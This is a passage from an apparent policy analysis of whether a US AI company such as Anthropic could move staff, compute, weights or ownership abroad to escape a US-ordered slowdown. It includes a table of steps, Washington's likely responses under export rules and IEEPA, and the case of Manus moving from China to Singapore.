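Most of these threats concerned a single market or state, so the companies could have left without giving up their American chips, banks and investors. They still usually stayed once the government offered changes or refused to back down. Leaving the United States would mean giving up far more, which supports Redwood's view that the threat would have little force. Leicht similarly argued that the administration knew Anthropic could not leave, so a public invitation from Europeans hoping to attract the company would give it no leverage and would let its critics call it disloyal.

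### Leaving gradually

A company could instead move more of its staff and computing abroad each year while keeping its American parent. Leicht recommended a similar shift, but to make the West less dependent on Washington rather than as an escape. He wanted allied governments to attract a "sizeable minority" of American developers' compute and business with public contracts, pension-fund investment and looser copyright rules. He also wanted them to keep Washington informed and let it set limits.

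Now that BIS has repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, no US law requires a company to keep a set share of its compute at home. The US government also supports some foreign projects, such as Stargate UAE. A new data centre in Norway would therefore probably cause little alarm, particularly if the company was still building larger ones in Texas.

Redwood expected a backlash even so, but its timing would probably depend on what the company moved, as the table suggests.

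| Step | Would Washington notice? | Could it stop the step? | Would US orders still bind the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more researchers in London | Yes, eventually, from leases and company reports | Not easily | Yes, through the parent |
| Rent large data centres from foreign companies | Yes, from chip sales and construction | Yes, by restricting chip exports | Yes, through the parent |
| Copy the newest weights abroad | Perhaps not at first | Yes, with a licence requirement | Yes, through the parent |
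| Transfer ownership of the models to a foreign subsidiary | Probably, from tax and company filings | Yes, probably under IEEPA | Yes, while the parent controls the subsidiary |
| Replace the US parent with a foreign one | Immediately | Yes, probably under IEEPA | Only partly, through chips, American staff and US business |

The company would remain under US control through the first four steps, however much work it had moved. An order to the parent could stop a London laboratory of 2,000 people as readily as one of 200. The company would have to take the last step to put its work beyond US control, and that is the step the president could block most easily. He would also be watching for it if a slowdown had already begun.

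The earlier steps would still make the last one less damaging. A company with a quarter of its business in Britain might qualify for the tax exception, and one that already rented large data centres from foreign owners could keep training after it lost its American ones. But these steps would take years, so a company would have to begin well before a slowdown.

Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, shows how a government may react late to a gradual departure. It moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. At the end of December, Meta announced that it would buy the company. The following week, China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and technology transfer. China announced the investigation even though Manus built its product on other companies' models and had no giant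 training clusters to move, which made leaving much easier for it than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic.
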